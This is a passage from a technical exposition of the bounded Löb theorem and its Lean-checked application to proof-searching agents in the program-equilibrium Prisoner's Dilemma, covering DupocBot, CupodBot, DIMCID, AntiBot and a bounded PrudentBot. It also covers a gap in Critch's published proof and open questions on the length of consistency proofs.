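Two outcomes are consistent with this program. Perhaps a short enough proof exists, in which case L finds it, goes left, and makes the sentence true. Or perhaps no such proof exists and L goes right. The second outcome looks more likely, because a proof that L goes left would apparently have to begin by showing that L finds that very proof. But the bounded form of Löb's theorem implies that L goes left whenever k is large enough. (The best-known agent of this kind is DupocBot(k), which cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent cooperates with it.)

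### How arithmetic refers to its own proofs

Peano arithmetic is a set of axioms for the natural numbers, covering addition, multiplication and induction. Its sentences mention only numbers, so it can refer to proofs only through numbers that stand for them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to assign a number to every formula and every proof, a method now called Gödel coding.

The basic step is to pack two numbers into one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) codes program text by packing x and y into (x + y)² + y. The pair 2, 3 becomes 5² + 3 = 28. Unpacking 28 starts with the largest square that doesn't exceed it, which is 25. So x + y = 5, the remainder gives y = 3, and x = 2. Packing pairs inside pairs produces a single number for a list of symbols, a formula or a whole proof.

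A program can check whether m is the code of a valid proof of the sentence with code n, and Peano arithmetic can express every calculation that a program can carry out. It therefore has a formula for "some number codes a proof of φ". Logicians abbreviate this formula as □φ and call □ the provability predicate. They write ⊢ φ for the claim that φ has a proof. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that ⊢ φ is a statement we make about arithmetic from outside. But □φ is itself a sentence of arithmetic, so it can occur inside other sentences and in proofs.

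Three rules connect the two:

- Necessitation: if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ. A proof of φ is a finite text, and arithmetic can verify it.
- Distribution: ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- Inner necessitation: ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is the necessitation rule again, but proved within arithmetic.

Löb's argument also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any formula F(x), the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ such that ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code of ψ. The construction resembles a program that prints its own text. Let e be the function that takes the code of a formula θ(x) to the code of θ(⌜θ⌝), which applies θ to its own code. Let β(x) be the formula F(e(x)), and let ψ be the sentence β(⌜β⌝). Then ψ is true exactly when F holds of e(⌜β⌝), which is the code of β(⌜β⌝) and so the code of ψ.

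### Löb's theorem and its proof

The theorem states that if ⊢ □p → p, then ⊢ p.

Critch illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The statement "if arithmetic proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true" seems harmless, but if arithmetic could prove it, then by Löb's theorem arithmetic could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false. When p is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that if arithmetic proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

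The standard proof runs as follows.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ with ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → p).
2. Necessitation, applied to the left-to-right half, gives ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → p)).
3. Distributing □ twice gives ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □p).
4. By inner necessitation, ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ. So ⊢ □ψ → □p.
5. By hypothesis, ⊢ □p → p. So ⊢ □ψ → p.
6. The right-to-left half of step 1 now gives ⊢ ψ.
7. By necessitation, ⊢ □ψ.
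8. Steps 5 and 7 give ⊢ p.

In type theory, Löb's theorem implies that a consistent language obeying the three rules cannot contain an evaluator for all of its own types. Let □A be the type of program texts of type A. An evaluator that turned every such text into an element of A would have type □A → A. If the language contained such an evaluator for every type A, Löb's theorem would supply an element of every type, including the type of proofs of 0 = 1. An evaluator with fuel avoids the problem because it may return "none" instead of an element of A.

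Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein machine-checked several variations of Löb's theorem in Agda. In Isabelle, Paulson machine-checked Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and Bailitis and colleagues have since extended that work. All these developments concern proofs of unlimited length.

### Why one fixed limit is not enough

Write □ₖp for the sentence "p has a proof of at most k symbols". Löb's theorem becomes false if we replace □ by □ₖ for a fixed number k. For example, take k = 40, let p be 0 = 1, and assume arithmetic is consistent. Only finitely many texts have 40 symbols or fewer, and arithmetic can prove of each one that it isn't a proof of 0 = 1. So arithmetic proves that □₄₀(0 = 1) is false. A false statement implies anything, so arithmetic also proves □₄₀(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, but it does not prove 0 = 1.

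Arithmetic can therefore prove its own reliability for proofs up to any particular length, but not for all lengths at once. The proof of reliability may itself be long, however. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10⁶⁸ texts of length 40, and an agent limited to proofs of length 40 cannot use a proof that checks them one at a time. Shorter proofs may exist, but as Duclaux and colleagues note, a proof that a search failed can be too long for the limit of that search.

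Critch's version avoids this by making k a variable. The sentence p becomes a formula p(k), and one proof of the hypothesis must cover every k. This proof has a fixed length, and an agent that needs the case k = 1,000,000 only has to write that number into it. In the usual notation of Peano arithmetic, the number would take about a million symbols, since 5 is written SSSSS0, where S means "the successor of". Critch assumes binary notation, in which 5 is 101 and a million has 20 digits. In general, k takes about lg k symbols.

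### The bounded theorem

Let S be a proof system that can express computable functions, writes k in about lg k symbols and allows abbreviations within proofs. Critch measures proof length in symbols instead of lines, because a proof of three lines may have a first line too long for any computer to store. Each rule from the standard proof then needs a length:

- Bounded necessitation: if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then ⊢ □ₖφ.
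- Bounded inner necessitation: ⊢ □ₖφ → □_{E(k)}□ₖφ.
- Implication distribution: ⊢ □ₐ(φ → ψ) → (□_bφ → □_{a+b+c}ψ), for a constant c.
- Quantifier distribution: if ∀k φ(k) has a proof of N symbols, then ⊢ ∀k □_{C+2N+lg k}φ(k), for a constant C.

The function E in the second rule is the proof expansion function. If φ has a proof with k symbols, E(k) symbols are enough to prove that such a proof exists. Critch defines E as any computable function large enough for the two necessitation rules to hold. To prove that a text is a valid proof, one has to encode the text and check each of its lines. The code can be about as long as the text, and checking a line mostly means comparing strings of symbols, so Critch thought it reasonable to expect E(k) to be proportional to k, but did not prove it.

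Write g ≺ f if f(k) eventually exceeds M × g(k) for every constant M. Critch's theorem of 2016, which appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, is as follows. Suppose that p(k) is a formula with one free variable and that f is a computable function with E(O(lg k)) ≺ f(k). Then there is a number k̂ such that

if ⊢ ∀k (□_{f(k)}p(k) → p(k)), then ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k).

The condition on f is that it grows faster than E(C lg k) for every constant C. If E(k) is proportional to k, then f(k) = k easily satisfies this.

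For the agent L, let p(k) be "L with limit k goes left". The hypothesis follows from the text of L's program, since L goes left if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that it goes left. The theorem then gives a proof that L goes left for every k above k̂.

### Where "for all sufficiently large k" comes from

The proof has the same structure as Löb's, except that each □ has a limit on proof length. Critch chooses functions g and h such that lg k ≺ g(k) and E(g(k)) ≺ h(k) ≺ f(k).

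1. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ(k) with ⊢ ∀k (ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)}ψ(k) → p(k))). One proof of fixed length covers every k.
2. By quantifier distribution, the left-to-right half has a proof of O(lg k) symbols for each k.
3. Distributing twice gives ⊢ ∀k (□_{g(k)}ψ(k) → (□_{h(k)}□_{g(k)}ψ(k) → □_{m(k)}p(k))), where m(k) = g(k) + h(k) + O(lg k).
4. Beyond some k₁, m(k) is less than f(k), so □_{m(k)}p(k) implies □_{f(k)}p(k). By hypothesis, this implies p(k).
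5. Bounded inner necessitation gives □_{g(k)}ψ(k) → □_{E(g(k))}□_{g(k)}ψ(k). Beyond some k₂, which we may take to be at least k₁, E(g(k)) is less than h(k), and we can replace E(g(k)) by h(k).
6. Combining steps 3 to 5, □_{g(k)}ψ(k) → p(k) for all k > k₂. By step 1, this is equivalent to ψ(k). So ψ(k) has a single proof for all k > k₂, of some fixed length N.
7. By quantifier distribution again, each ψ(k) with k > k₂ has a proof of about 2N + lg k symbols.
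8. Beyond some k̂, that length is less than g(k). So □_{g(k)}ψ(k) holds, and step 6 gives p(k).

The limit must be large enough for the proof of ψ(k) in step 8, for a proof that this proof exists in step 5, and for both together in step 4. As an invented example, suppose N is 10,000 and E(a) is 10a. For k a little above 200,000, lg k is about 18, so the proof of ψ(k) has about 20,018 symbols. The proof that it exists may take ten times as many, or 200,180. Together they come to 220,198, not counting the small overheads in step 3. With these figures, the argument that L goes left works only if L's limit is at least about 220,000.

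This is also how the proof avoids the apparent regress. L requires a proof about all large k, which is much shorter than most of the limits it covers and doesn't have to contain a description of itself.

### The gap in the published proof

In July 2026 Levine was preparing the Math for AI Safety (MAIS) repository, a collection of open problems for mathematicians. An AI model had drafted many of the problems, and Levine asked another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to audit them. While checking a problem about bounded Löb, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair, which the repository lists as MAIS-P2. On July 28 Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X.

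Levine calls the condition that the theorem needs "internal domination", presumably meaning that S itself must prove that f outgrows the other functions. The 2016 statement requires only that f does outgrow them, whether or not S can prove it. This is not enough for step 4, whose conclusion is a theorem of S about all k > k₁. S can reach that conclusion only by proving that m(k) < f(k) for all those k. Steps 5 and 8 also rely on inequalities that S must prove.

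The difference makes the 2016 statement false. Suppose S is consistent, and let p(k) be "no number up to k codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S". Let f(k) be k if p(k) holds, and 0 otherwise.

1. Since S is consistent, p(k) is true for every k. So f(k) is always k, which grows fast enough as long as E(O(lg k)) ≺ k.
2. S proves □_{f(k)}p(k) → p(k) for all k, by considering two cases. If p(k) holds, so does the implication. If p(k) fails, then f(k) = 0, and no proof has 0 symbols, so the left side is false and the implication holds again.
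3. The theorem would therefore give ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k). This amounts to a proof in S that S is consistent, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Here f equals the function that returns its input unchanged. If we define f(k) directly as k, the counterexample disappears, because S can prove that k outgrows lg k. So whether the theorem holds depends on how we define f, not only on its values. Function extensionality hides this distinction, just as it hides the difference in running time between two sorting methods.

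If the corrected hypothesis requires S to prove the necessary inequalities, the agent L is unaffected. Its limit is k, and for a linear or polynomial E the inequalities are elementary facts about logarithms that Peano arithmetic can prove.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper with proofs in Lean, gave the first machine-checked version. According to Levine, it proves a version of Critch's theorem in a "bespoke proof calculus", a set of proof rules made for the purpose. Such a result applies to agents that search for proofs in that calculus. For an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic, someone still has to show that Peano arithmetic satisfies the length rules, of which bounded inner necessitation is by far the hardest to prove.

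### A proof for Peano arithmetic

In their later paper, Duclaux and colleagues supply this missing part for a concrete system. It consists of Peano arithmetic with two extra constants for an agent's actions, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. They set the limit to k from the start, and prove that

if ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□ₖφ(k) → φ(k)), then there is a k₂ such that φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k > k₂.

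This conclusion suits an agent that searches for proofs, because it guarantees that the proof fits within the agent's own limit. Critch's conclusion guarantees one proof of the general statement. For large k, this also guarantees a proof within each agent's limit, since writing k into the general proof adds only about lg k symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues prove bounded inner necessitation with a polynomial P of degree 16 in place of Critch's linear estimate. If φ(k) has a proof of at most ℓ symbols, then the sentence □_ℓφ(k) has a proof of at most P(ℓ) symbols, and the system itself proves this for all k at once. They count symbols so that a proof is never shorter than the sentence it proves, so a bound that depends only on ℓ already accounts for the length of φ(k).

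This rule accounts for about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean. An earlier stage of 23,000 lines had derived the bounded theorem by assuming the rule. AI models wrote most of the code, but Lean's kernel checks every proof, and the development adds no axioms to Lean's standard three. To understand what the theorems mean, a reader has to examine ten definitions and trust an existing library of formal logic.

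The argument applies the degree-16 polynomial only to short proofs, so the polynomial can grow much faster than a linear function without breaking the argument. In step 5, the proof to be checked has g(k) symbols, and g(k) only has to outgrow lg k. If g(k) = (lg k)², for example, its 16th power is (lg k)³², and k eventually outgrows every fixed power of lg k. This leaves room for h(k) between P(g(k)) and k.

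The argument would fail if E were exponential. If E(a) were 2ᵃ, then E(C lg k) would be kᶜ, which f(k) = k doesn't outgrow when C ≥ 1.

### How large is large enough?

The weaker bound greatly raises the threshold, even though the theorem looks the same. If g(k) = (lg k)² and E(a) = 10a, the inequality E(g(k)) < k holds once k passes about 1,000. If E(a) = a¹⁶, the inequality becomes (lg k)³² < k, which, apart from the very smallest values of k, holds only above 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. No physical computer could store a proof of that length. The true threshold may be much lower, because the degree of 16 is an upper bound from one particular proof, and a more careful analysis might bring it down to Critch's linear estimate.

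Duclaux and colleagues show that a threshold exists but don't compute it. At several points they use Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof of any sentence that holds in every model of the axioms but gives no bound on the proof's length. Their result therefore doesn't determine what L does with a limit of a million symbols. L may find its proof and go left, or the limit may be far below the threshold, in which case L may go right. A modeller can't use the result to check whether a particular agent's budget is large enough.

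Levine poses the missing calculation as open problem MAIS-01. Suppose that S proves □P → P in at most k symbols, where □ means provability with no limit on proof length and |P| is the length of P. The problem is to find the smallest function F such that S must then prove P in at most F(k, |P|) symbols. A polynomial upper bound on F with explicit constants, for one standard system, would give a specific proof length that is enough for the argument to work.

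Most of the length of the standard proof of Löb's theorem comes from step 7. The first six steps should take a number of symbols that grows modestly with k and |P|. Step 7 requires a proof that everything up to that point is a valid proof, so its length depends on how much proofs expand when arithmetic verifies them. If that expansion is polynomial, as Duclaux and colleagues prove for their system, F should be polynomial too. We would still need to find the constants and a lower bound showing how much of the expansion is unavoidable.

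As a small first experiment, Levine suggests writing a bounded proof search for a weak system, giving it two specific agents that search for proofs about each other, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for a family of agents would show whether the smallest k grows polynomially with the length of the agents' descriptions.

Even an exact threshold would be a number of symbols, not computation steps. Verifying a proof of 220,000 symbols is quick, but an agent that searches for one by trying every text in a 50-symbol alphabet may have to try more than 10^370,000 texts. Duclaux and colleagues likewise treat the search as finite but impractical, and they work out what their agents do by proving theorems instead of running the agents. An agent like L therefore has a limit on the length of the proofs it may use, but its program would never finish on a real machine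 without a much better way to find them.

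## What has been machine-checked about agents that search for proofs within a limit?

The bounded form of Löb's theorem determines what an agent does when it searches for a proof about itself. Duclaux and colleagues apply it, along with other tools, to pairs of programs that search for proofs about each other, and they check their results in Lean. They work out the outcome for most of these pairs and show that the remaining outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

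### Games between programs

In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who defect get 0 each. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1.

Suppose each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's text before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of DefectBot, which always defects, are a program equilibrium. Two copies of DupocBot(k) are another if k is large enough. They cooperate, so each player gets 2. A player who switches to a program that defects gets 0, because DupocBot(k) then finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

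Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) define a counterpart to DupocBot in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. CupodBot(k) defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise it cooperates. They use it to show that the limit can change the outcome. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 characters, while CupodBot(10⁹) defects against DefectBot because a billion characters is more than enough for such a proof.

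### Programs and hypotheses in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues use a deep embedding. A program is a term of a type called Prog, and the hypothesis it tries to prove is a term of another type, Formula. In slightly simplified notation, DupocBot is:

```
def DupocBot (k : Nat) : Prog :=
  .search k
    (.plays .opp .self C)   -- my opponent cooperates with me
    (.const C)              -- if this has a short enough proof
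    (.const D)              -- if it does not
```

The search instruction takes a limit, a hypothesis and two programs. It continues with the first program if the hypothesis has a proof within the limit, and with the second otherwise. The symbol .opp stands for the opponent, and .self stands for the program itself, which lets a program refer to itself without containing a copy of its own text.

A hypothesis can state that one program plays a certain action against another, that two programs have the same text, or that another hypothesis has a proof of at most j symbols. Formula also includes negation and implication.

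Some programs simulate their opponents instead of searching for proofs. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. A simulation can go on forever. MirrorBot runs its opponent against MirrorBot and copies the result, so two MirrorBots never reach an answer. The evaluator therefore takes fuel, which limits how long it can run, and a program counts as playing an action if the evaluator returns that action for some amount of fuel.

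### The length of a proof

The programs search for proofs in S, the extension of Peano arithmetic for which Duclaux and colleagues proved the bounded Löb theorem. S has two action constants, c_C for cooperation and c_D for defection. Its action axiom leaves open which constant is 0 and which is 1.

A proof in S is a tree. Each node has a set of formulas, at least one of which must be true, and each step between nodes follows a rule of logic. Each node adds 1 plus the number of symbols in its formulas to the proof's length, so a formula that appears in ten nodes is counted ten times. A proof with three nodes, whose formulas have 9, 12 and 20 symbols, has length 10 + 13 + 21 = 44.

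Duclaux and colleagues chose this measure of proof length partly so that only finitely many proofs have length at most k, which makes the search finite. To ensure this, they also count the symbols in any example used to prove that something exists. Suppose a proof concludes "some x satisfies φ" where φ doesn't mention x. The example can then be any term, and it doesn't appear in the proof's formulas. If its symbols weren't counted, infinitely many proofs would have the same length.

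The other property is that every symbol adds 1 to a proof's length, so swapping c_C and c_D throughout a proof doesn't change its length. This determines the outcome when DupocBot plays CupodBot.

### What a reader has to trust

The ten definitions that a reader has to examine cover:

- the language and axioms of S, the length of a proof, and the formula □ₖ;
- the number that codes each program, and the expressions that name programs and formulas inside a sentence;
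- the general pattern of each hypothesis, and the exact sentence that a search looks for in a given match;
- the way a simulated program refers to the players, and the evaluator.

For instance, if the definition of a hypothesis swapped the two players by mistake, DupocBot would look for a proof that it cooperates with its opponent. Lean would then accept valid theorems about the wrong program.

The rest of the code doesn't need to be read this way. Models from Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable families wrote most of it, while Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and theorem statements themselves. The work took about two months. The code contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, none with an unfinished proof. It builds on Foundation, a Lean library of formal logic. Foundation depends on Mathlib, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

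### DupocBot against DefectBot

When DupocBot(k) plays DefectBot, both defect for every k. The proof uses the soundness of S, meaning that every sentence S proves is true of the natural numbers when c_C is 0 and c_D is 1. DefectBot never cooperates, so "DefectBot cooperates with DupocBot(k)" is false. Since S is sound, this sentence has no proof in S of any length. The search for a proof therefore fails, and DupocBot(k) defects.

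Soundness also implies that no program can exploit DupocBot(k), that is, defect while DupocBot(k) cooperates. DupocBot(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof in S that its opponent cooperates too, and whatever S proves is true.

These arguments do not involve the length of any proof, so they hold for every k. Length does matter when showing that a search succeeds. CooperateBot always cooperates, but DupocBot(k) cooperates with it only after finding a proof of this. A single proof in S shows that CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k) for every k, so DupocBot(k) cooperates once k is slightly larger than the length of that proof. Duclaux and colleagues don't calculate this length, because they obtain the proof from Gödel's completeness theorem. They label each outcome theorem as holding either for every k or only for all sufficiently large k.

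### DupocBot against a copy of itself

For all sufficiently large k, two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate. A short enough proof that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy would make it cooperate, so such a proof exists by the bounded Löb theorem. The agent L, which waits for a proof that it goes left, goes left for the same reason.

When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, about 95% wrongly guessed that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

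By the same reasoning, two copies of CupodBot(k) defect against each other when k is large. The statement "CupodBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)" is true if it has a short enough proof, and this again implies that, for large k, there is such a proof for both copies to find. CupodBot therefore gets 0 against its copy, while DupocBot gets 2, even though CupodBot cooperates by default and DupocBot defects by default.

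Whether DupocBot cooperates depends on what S can prove about the opponent, so a redundant instruction in one of the programs need not prevent cooperation, as it would if the program texts had to be identical.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates when they meet, but could not prove it. Each program is the other with C and D exchanged, but Critch and colleagues explain that exchanging the letters in a program does not exchange them in the proof system it uses. If C is 0 and D is 1, a statement about cooperation may have a shorter proof than the matching statement about defection, and only one of the proofs may fit within k. Symmetry therefore does not establish that the programs take opposite actions. If they did, DupocBot(k) would have to be the one that defects, because CupodBot(k) would otherwise exploit it.

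Duclaux and colleagues designed S to remove this difficulty, and their proof goes as follows.

1. Take any proof in S and exchange c_C and c_D throughout. The rules of logic and the axioms of Peano arithmetic are the same for both constants. The action axiom becomes "one is 1 and the other is 0", which S includes as an axiom too. The result is therefore a valid proof of the exchanged sentence, with the same length.
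2. Exchanging the constants in a sentence about a program must also turn it into a sentence about the mirror image. A plain number would fail here, since the number that codes DupocBot contains neither constant. Duclaux and colleagues instead name both DupocBot and CupodBot by a shared number together with the two constants in a certain order. Exchanging the constants turns one name into the other.
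3. A search by a program therefore succeeds exactly when the matching search by its mirror image succeeds. It follows that a program and its mirror image always take opposite actions against each other.
4. So either DupocBot(k) or CupodBot(k) defects, and the other cooperates. No program can exploit DupocBot(k), so DupocBot(k) defects.

The outcome holds for every k. This settles the conjecture for S, but not for every system that Critch and colleagues allow, since they required only general properties of efficient proof systems. Step 1 fails in a system whose proofs about the two actions differ by even one symbol.

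### DIMCID against any opponent

DIMCID(k) ("defect if my cooperation implies defection") searches for a proof of at most k symbols that, if it cooperates, its opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for any opponent, DIMCID(k) defects once k is large enough. This contradicts Critch and colleagues, who give the match between DIMCID(k) and CooperateBot as an easy exercise, with the answer that both cooperate. Their answer seems right because CooperateBot never defects. But DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection, and that implication is true whenever DIMCID defects, because its first part is then false.

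1. Let p be "DIMCID(k) defects" and q be "the opponent defects". The implication "if not p, then q" is equivalent to "p or q". So p is true exactly when "p or q" has a proof of at most k symbols.
2. A proof of p is almost a proof of "p or q".
3. So if p has a short enough proof, DIMCID(k) finds a proof of "p or q" and defects, which makes p true.
4. By the bounded Löb theorem, p has a proof for all sufficiently large k, whether or not q is true.

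(Going from p to "p or q" takes a few extra symbols, which the printed proof ignores. Critch and colleagues allow for them in similar proofs by using a limit of k/2 in Löb's theorem.)

The result also settles another of their open problems, which is what happens when DupocBot(k) meets DIMCID(k). For large k, DIMCID(k) defects, and DupocBot(k) defects too because it can't prove that DIMCID(k) cooperates.

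DIMCID(k) defects against any given opponent once k is large enough, but how large depends on the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that DIMCID behaves just like DefectBot, which holds for each opponent separately but not for any one DIMCID(k). A proof in S is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and DIMCID's hypothesis has to name the opponent, so a limit on proof length is in effect also a limit on the length of the programs an agent can reason about. Only finitely many proofs have at most k symbols, so DIMCID(k) can find a proof about only finitely many opponents, and it cooperates with all the others. For the same reason, DupocBot(k) cooperates with only finitely many of the programs that always cooperate.

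### Failed searches and AntiBot

A program that acts because its search failed is hard for others to predict. When a search with limit k fails, S cannot always prove in at most k symbols what the program does as a result. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against AntiBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

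1. Let φ be the sentence "AntiBot defects against AntiBot", and suppose φ has a proof of at most k symbols. Then AntiBot finds the proof and cooperates. But S is sound, so φ is true and AntiBot defects. This is a contradiction, so φ has no such proof.
2. The search therefore fails, AntiBot defects, and φ is true.
3. If S could always prove the result of a failed search within the limit of that search, then φ would have a proof of at most k symbols, which step 1 rules out.

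S can still prove φ with a longer proof, for example one that goes through every possible proof of at most k symbols.

AntiBot was made to defeat proofs about itself, but the same problem arises for a program that seems easy to understand. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof that its opponent is literally the program CupodBot(k). It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. DupocBot(k) is a different program and the proof system is sound, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k) for every k.

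DupocBot(k) cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates. Proving that DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) are different programs is easy, but proving that S contains no short proof that they are the same is harder, because S would have such a proof if it were inconsistent. A short enough proof that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates would lead to a proof, for some n close to k, of Con(n), the sentence "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction".

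1. Suppose S proves in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k).
2. CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates only if its search fails. A few more lines therefore prove that "DupocBot(k) is CupodBot(k)" has no proof of at most k symbols.
3. Anything follows from a contradiction. If a contradiction had a proof slightly shorter than k, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that the two programs are the same. By step 2 no such proof exists, so S can conclude that no contradiction has a proof of about k symbols.

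More exactly, S would prove Con(k − O(lg k)) in at most k + O((lg k)²) symbols. Nobody knows whether S has a proof that short. If DupocBot(k) finds its proof, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot(k) defects against an opponent that cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues study twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with a copy of itself. They determine the outcome for 69 pairs and show that the other nine depend on questions of this kind. One of the nine is DupocBot against DBot. DBot cooperates because DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so to prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot has to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails.

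### How long is a proof of bounded consistency?

For any particular n, S proves Con(n) by a finite check. Harvey Friedman showed in unpublished work of 1979 that any such proof must have at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. According to *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026), the proof of this lower bound uses a sentence that states that it has no short proof itself. AntiBot's hypothesis φ is such a sentence, because it is true exactly when it has no proof of at most k symbols. One can sketch the argument using AntiBot and the bounded rules that lead to Löb's theorem.

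1. Suppose φ had a proof of at most k symbols. Then S could prove that this proof exists in at most P(k) symbols, where P is the degree-16 polynomial of Duclaux and colleagues. But if the proof exists, AntiBot cooperates and φ is false. S would therefore have a contradiction with a proof of about P(k) + k symbols.
2. S can carry out this reasoning itself. So, with n = P(k) + k plus a small allowance, S has a short proof that Con(n) implies φ.
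3. A proof of Con(n) would therefore give a slightly longer proof of φ. Since φ has no proof of at most k symbols, the proof of Con(n) must have almost k symbols or more.

Since n is roughly k¹⁶, this gives a lower bound of about n^(1/16). A more efficient way to verify proofs would raise this bound. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), a survey by the logician Pavel Pudlák, gives a bound of order n/(log n)² for proofs that use Rosser's C-rule, which allows a proof to introduce a name for an object already proved to exist. Urquhart (2018) traces this second bound to a 1987 paper by Pudlák.

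Any such bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If S had a single proof that Con(n) holds for all n, substituting a particular n would add only about lg n symbols, far fewer than n^ε.

Pudlák also found an upper bound, polynomial in n, on the length of the shortest proof in S that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. A proof that checks every text of n symbols is exponentially long. S can give a much shorter one by defining truth for formulas of up to n symbols, though it can't define truth for all its sentences. It can then prove that the axioms are true and that each rule leads from true formulas to true formulas, so no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, a summary on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, lists Peano arithmetic among the theories that satisfy both this upper bound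 and Friedman's lower bound.

These results leave the nine pairs undecided. If k is a million, DupocBot needs a proof of at most a million symbols. Ignoring constants, the lower bound n/(log n)² is then about 2,500 symbols, so it doesn't exclude such a proof. Pudlák's survey also reports a linear upper bound, but only for certain theories with finitely many axioms, and Peano arithmetic has infinitely many. Even a linear bound might not guarantee a short enough proof, since a bound of 10n would allow ten million symbols.

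The difficulty arises partly because both programs have the same limit. Suppose DupocBot's limit K is larger than a suitable polynomial in k, while CupodTrollBot's limit is still k. Pudlák's upper bound then implies that DupocBot(K) can prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, so both cooperate.

A larger limit may not help as much if the opponent searches in a stronger system. A theory T can be strengthened by adding the axiom that T is consistent. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes Pudlák's conjecture that T has no proofs of length polynomial in n that the stronger theory is free of contradictions up to length n. If he is right, an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can't in general prove that an opponent's search fails when the opponent also has the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, unless the agent's limit is more than polynomially larger than the opponent's.

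### PrudentBot with and without a limit

The problem of failed searches first appeared in work on agents with no limit. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves, at any length, that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. They therefore introduce PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

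- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom stating its own consistency proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the condition about DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets the condition, but only because of the extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, since it would then prove its own consistency. With the extra axiom, there is a short proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues show that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and that no opponent can exploit it.

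They also expected that all their theorems would hold for agents with a limit on proof length, given the right parameters. Critch and colleagues were less sure and listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues answer that it exists. In their version both searches use the system S and the same limit k, and for large k it defects against CooperateBot. But whether it cooperates with DupocBot(k) or with a copy of itself depends on the length of consistency proofs. If proofs that a search failed don't fit within k, both players defect in both matches. So PrudentBot(k) exists as a program, but nobody has shown that it keeps the cooperation that made PrudentBot attractive.

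A possible remedy is to give the search about DefectBot a polynomially larger limit. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a program can construct polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency in polynomial time, at least for suitable theories, and even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that the construction always works. PrudentBot could then use a short general argument that the longer proof exists, without including that proof in its own reasoning. Duclaux and colleagues don't consider this version.

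Without limits on proof length, the theory is simpler. Barasz and colleagues define modal agents, whose actions depend only on what certain systems can prove about their opponents' actions. An algorithm can compute the result of any match between two modal agents, and Critch and colleagues report that it is fast enough for tournaments between dozens of them. ModalAgents, part of a Lean library published by A. M. Berns in 2026, contains a machine-checked version of this theory. Duclaux and colleagues describe it as the closest earlier work to theirs, and note that it has neither proof lengths nor an evaluator. ModalAgents therefore covers the unbounded PrudentBot but can't express whether a proof fits within k. No comparable algorithm is known for programs with limits, and Critch and colleagues list the logic it would need as an open problem.

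### Proof length and search time

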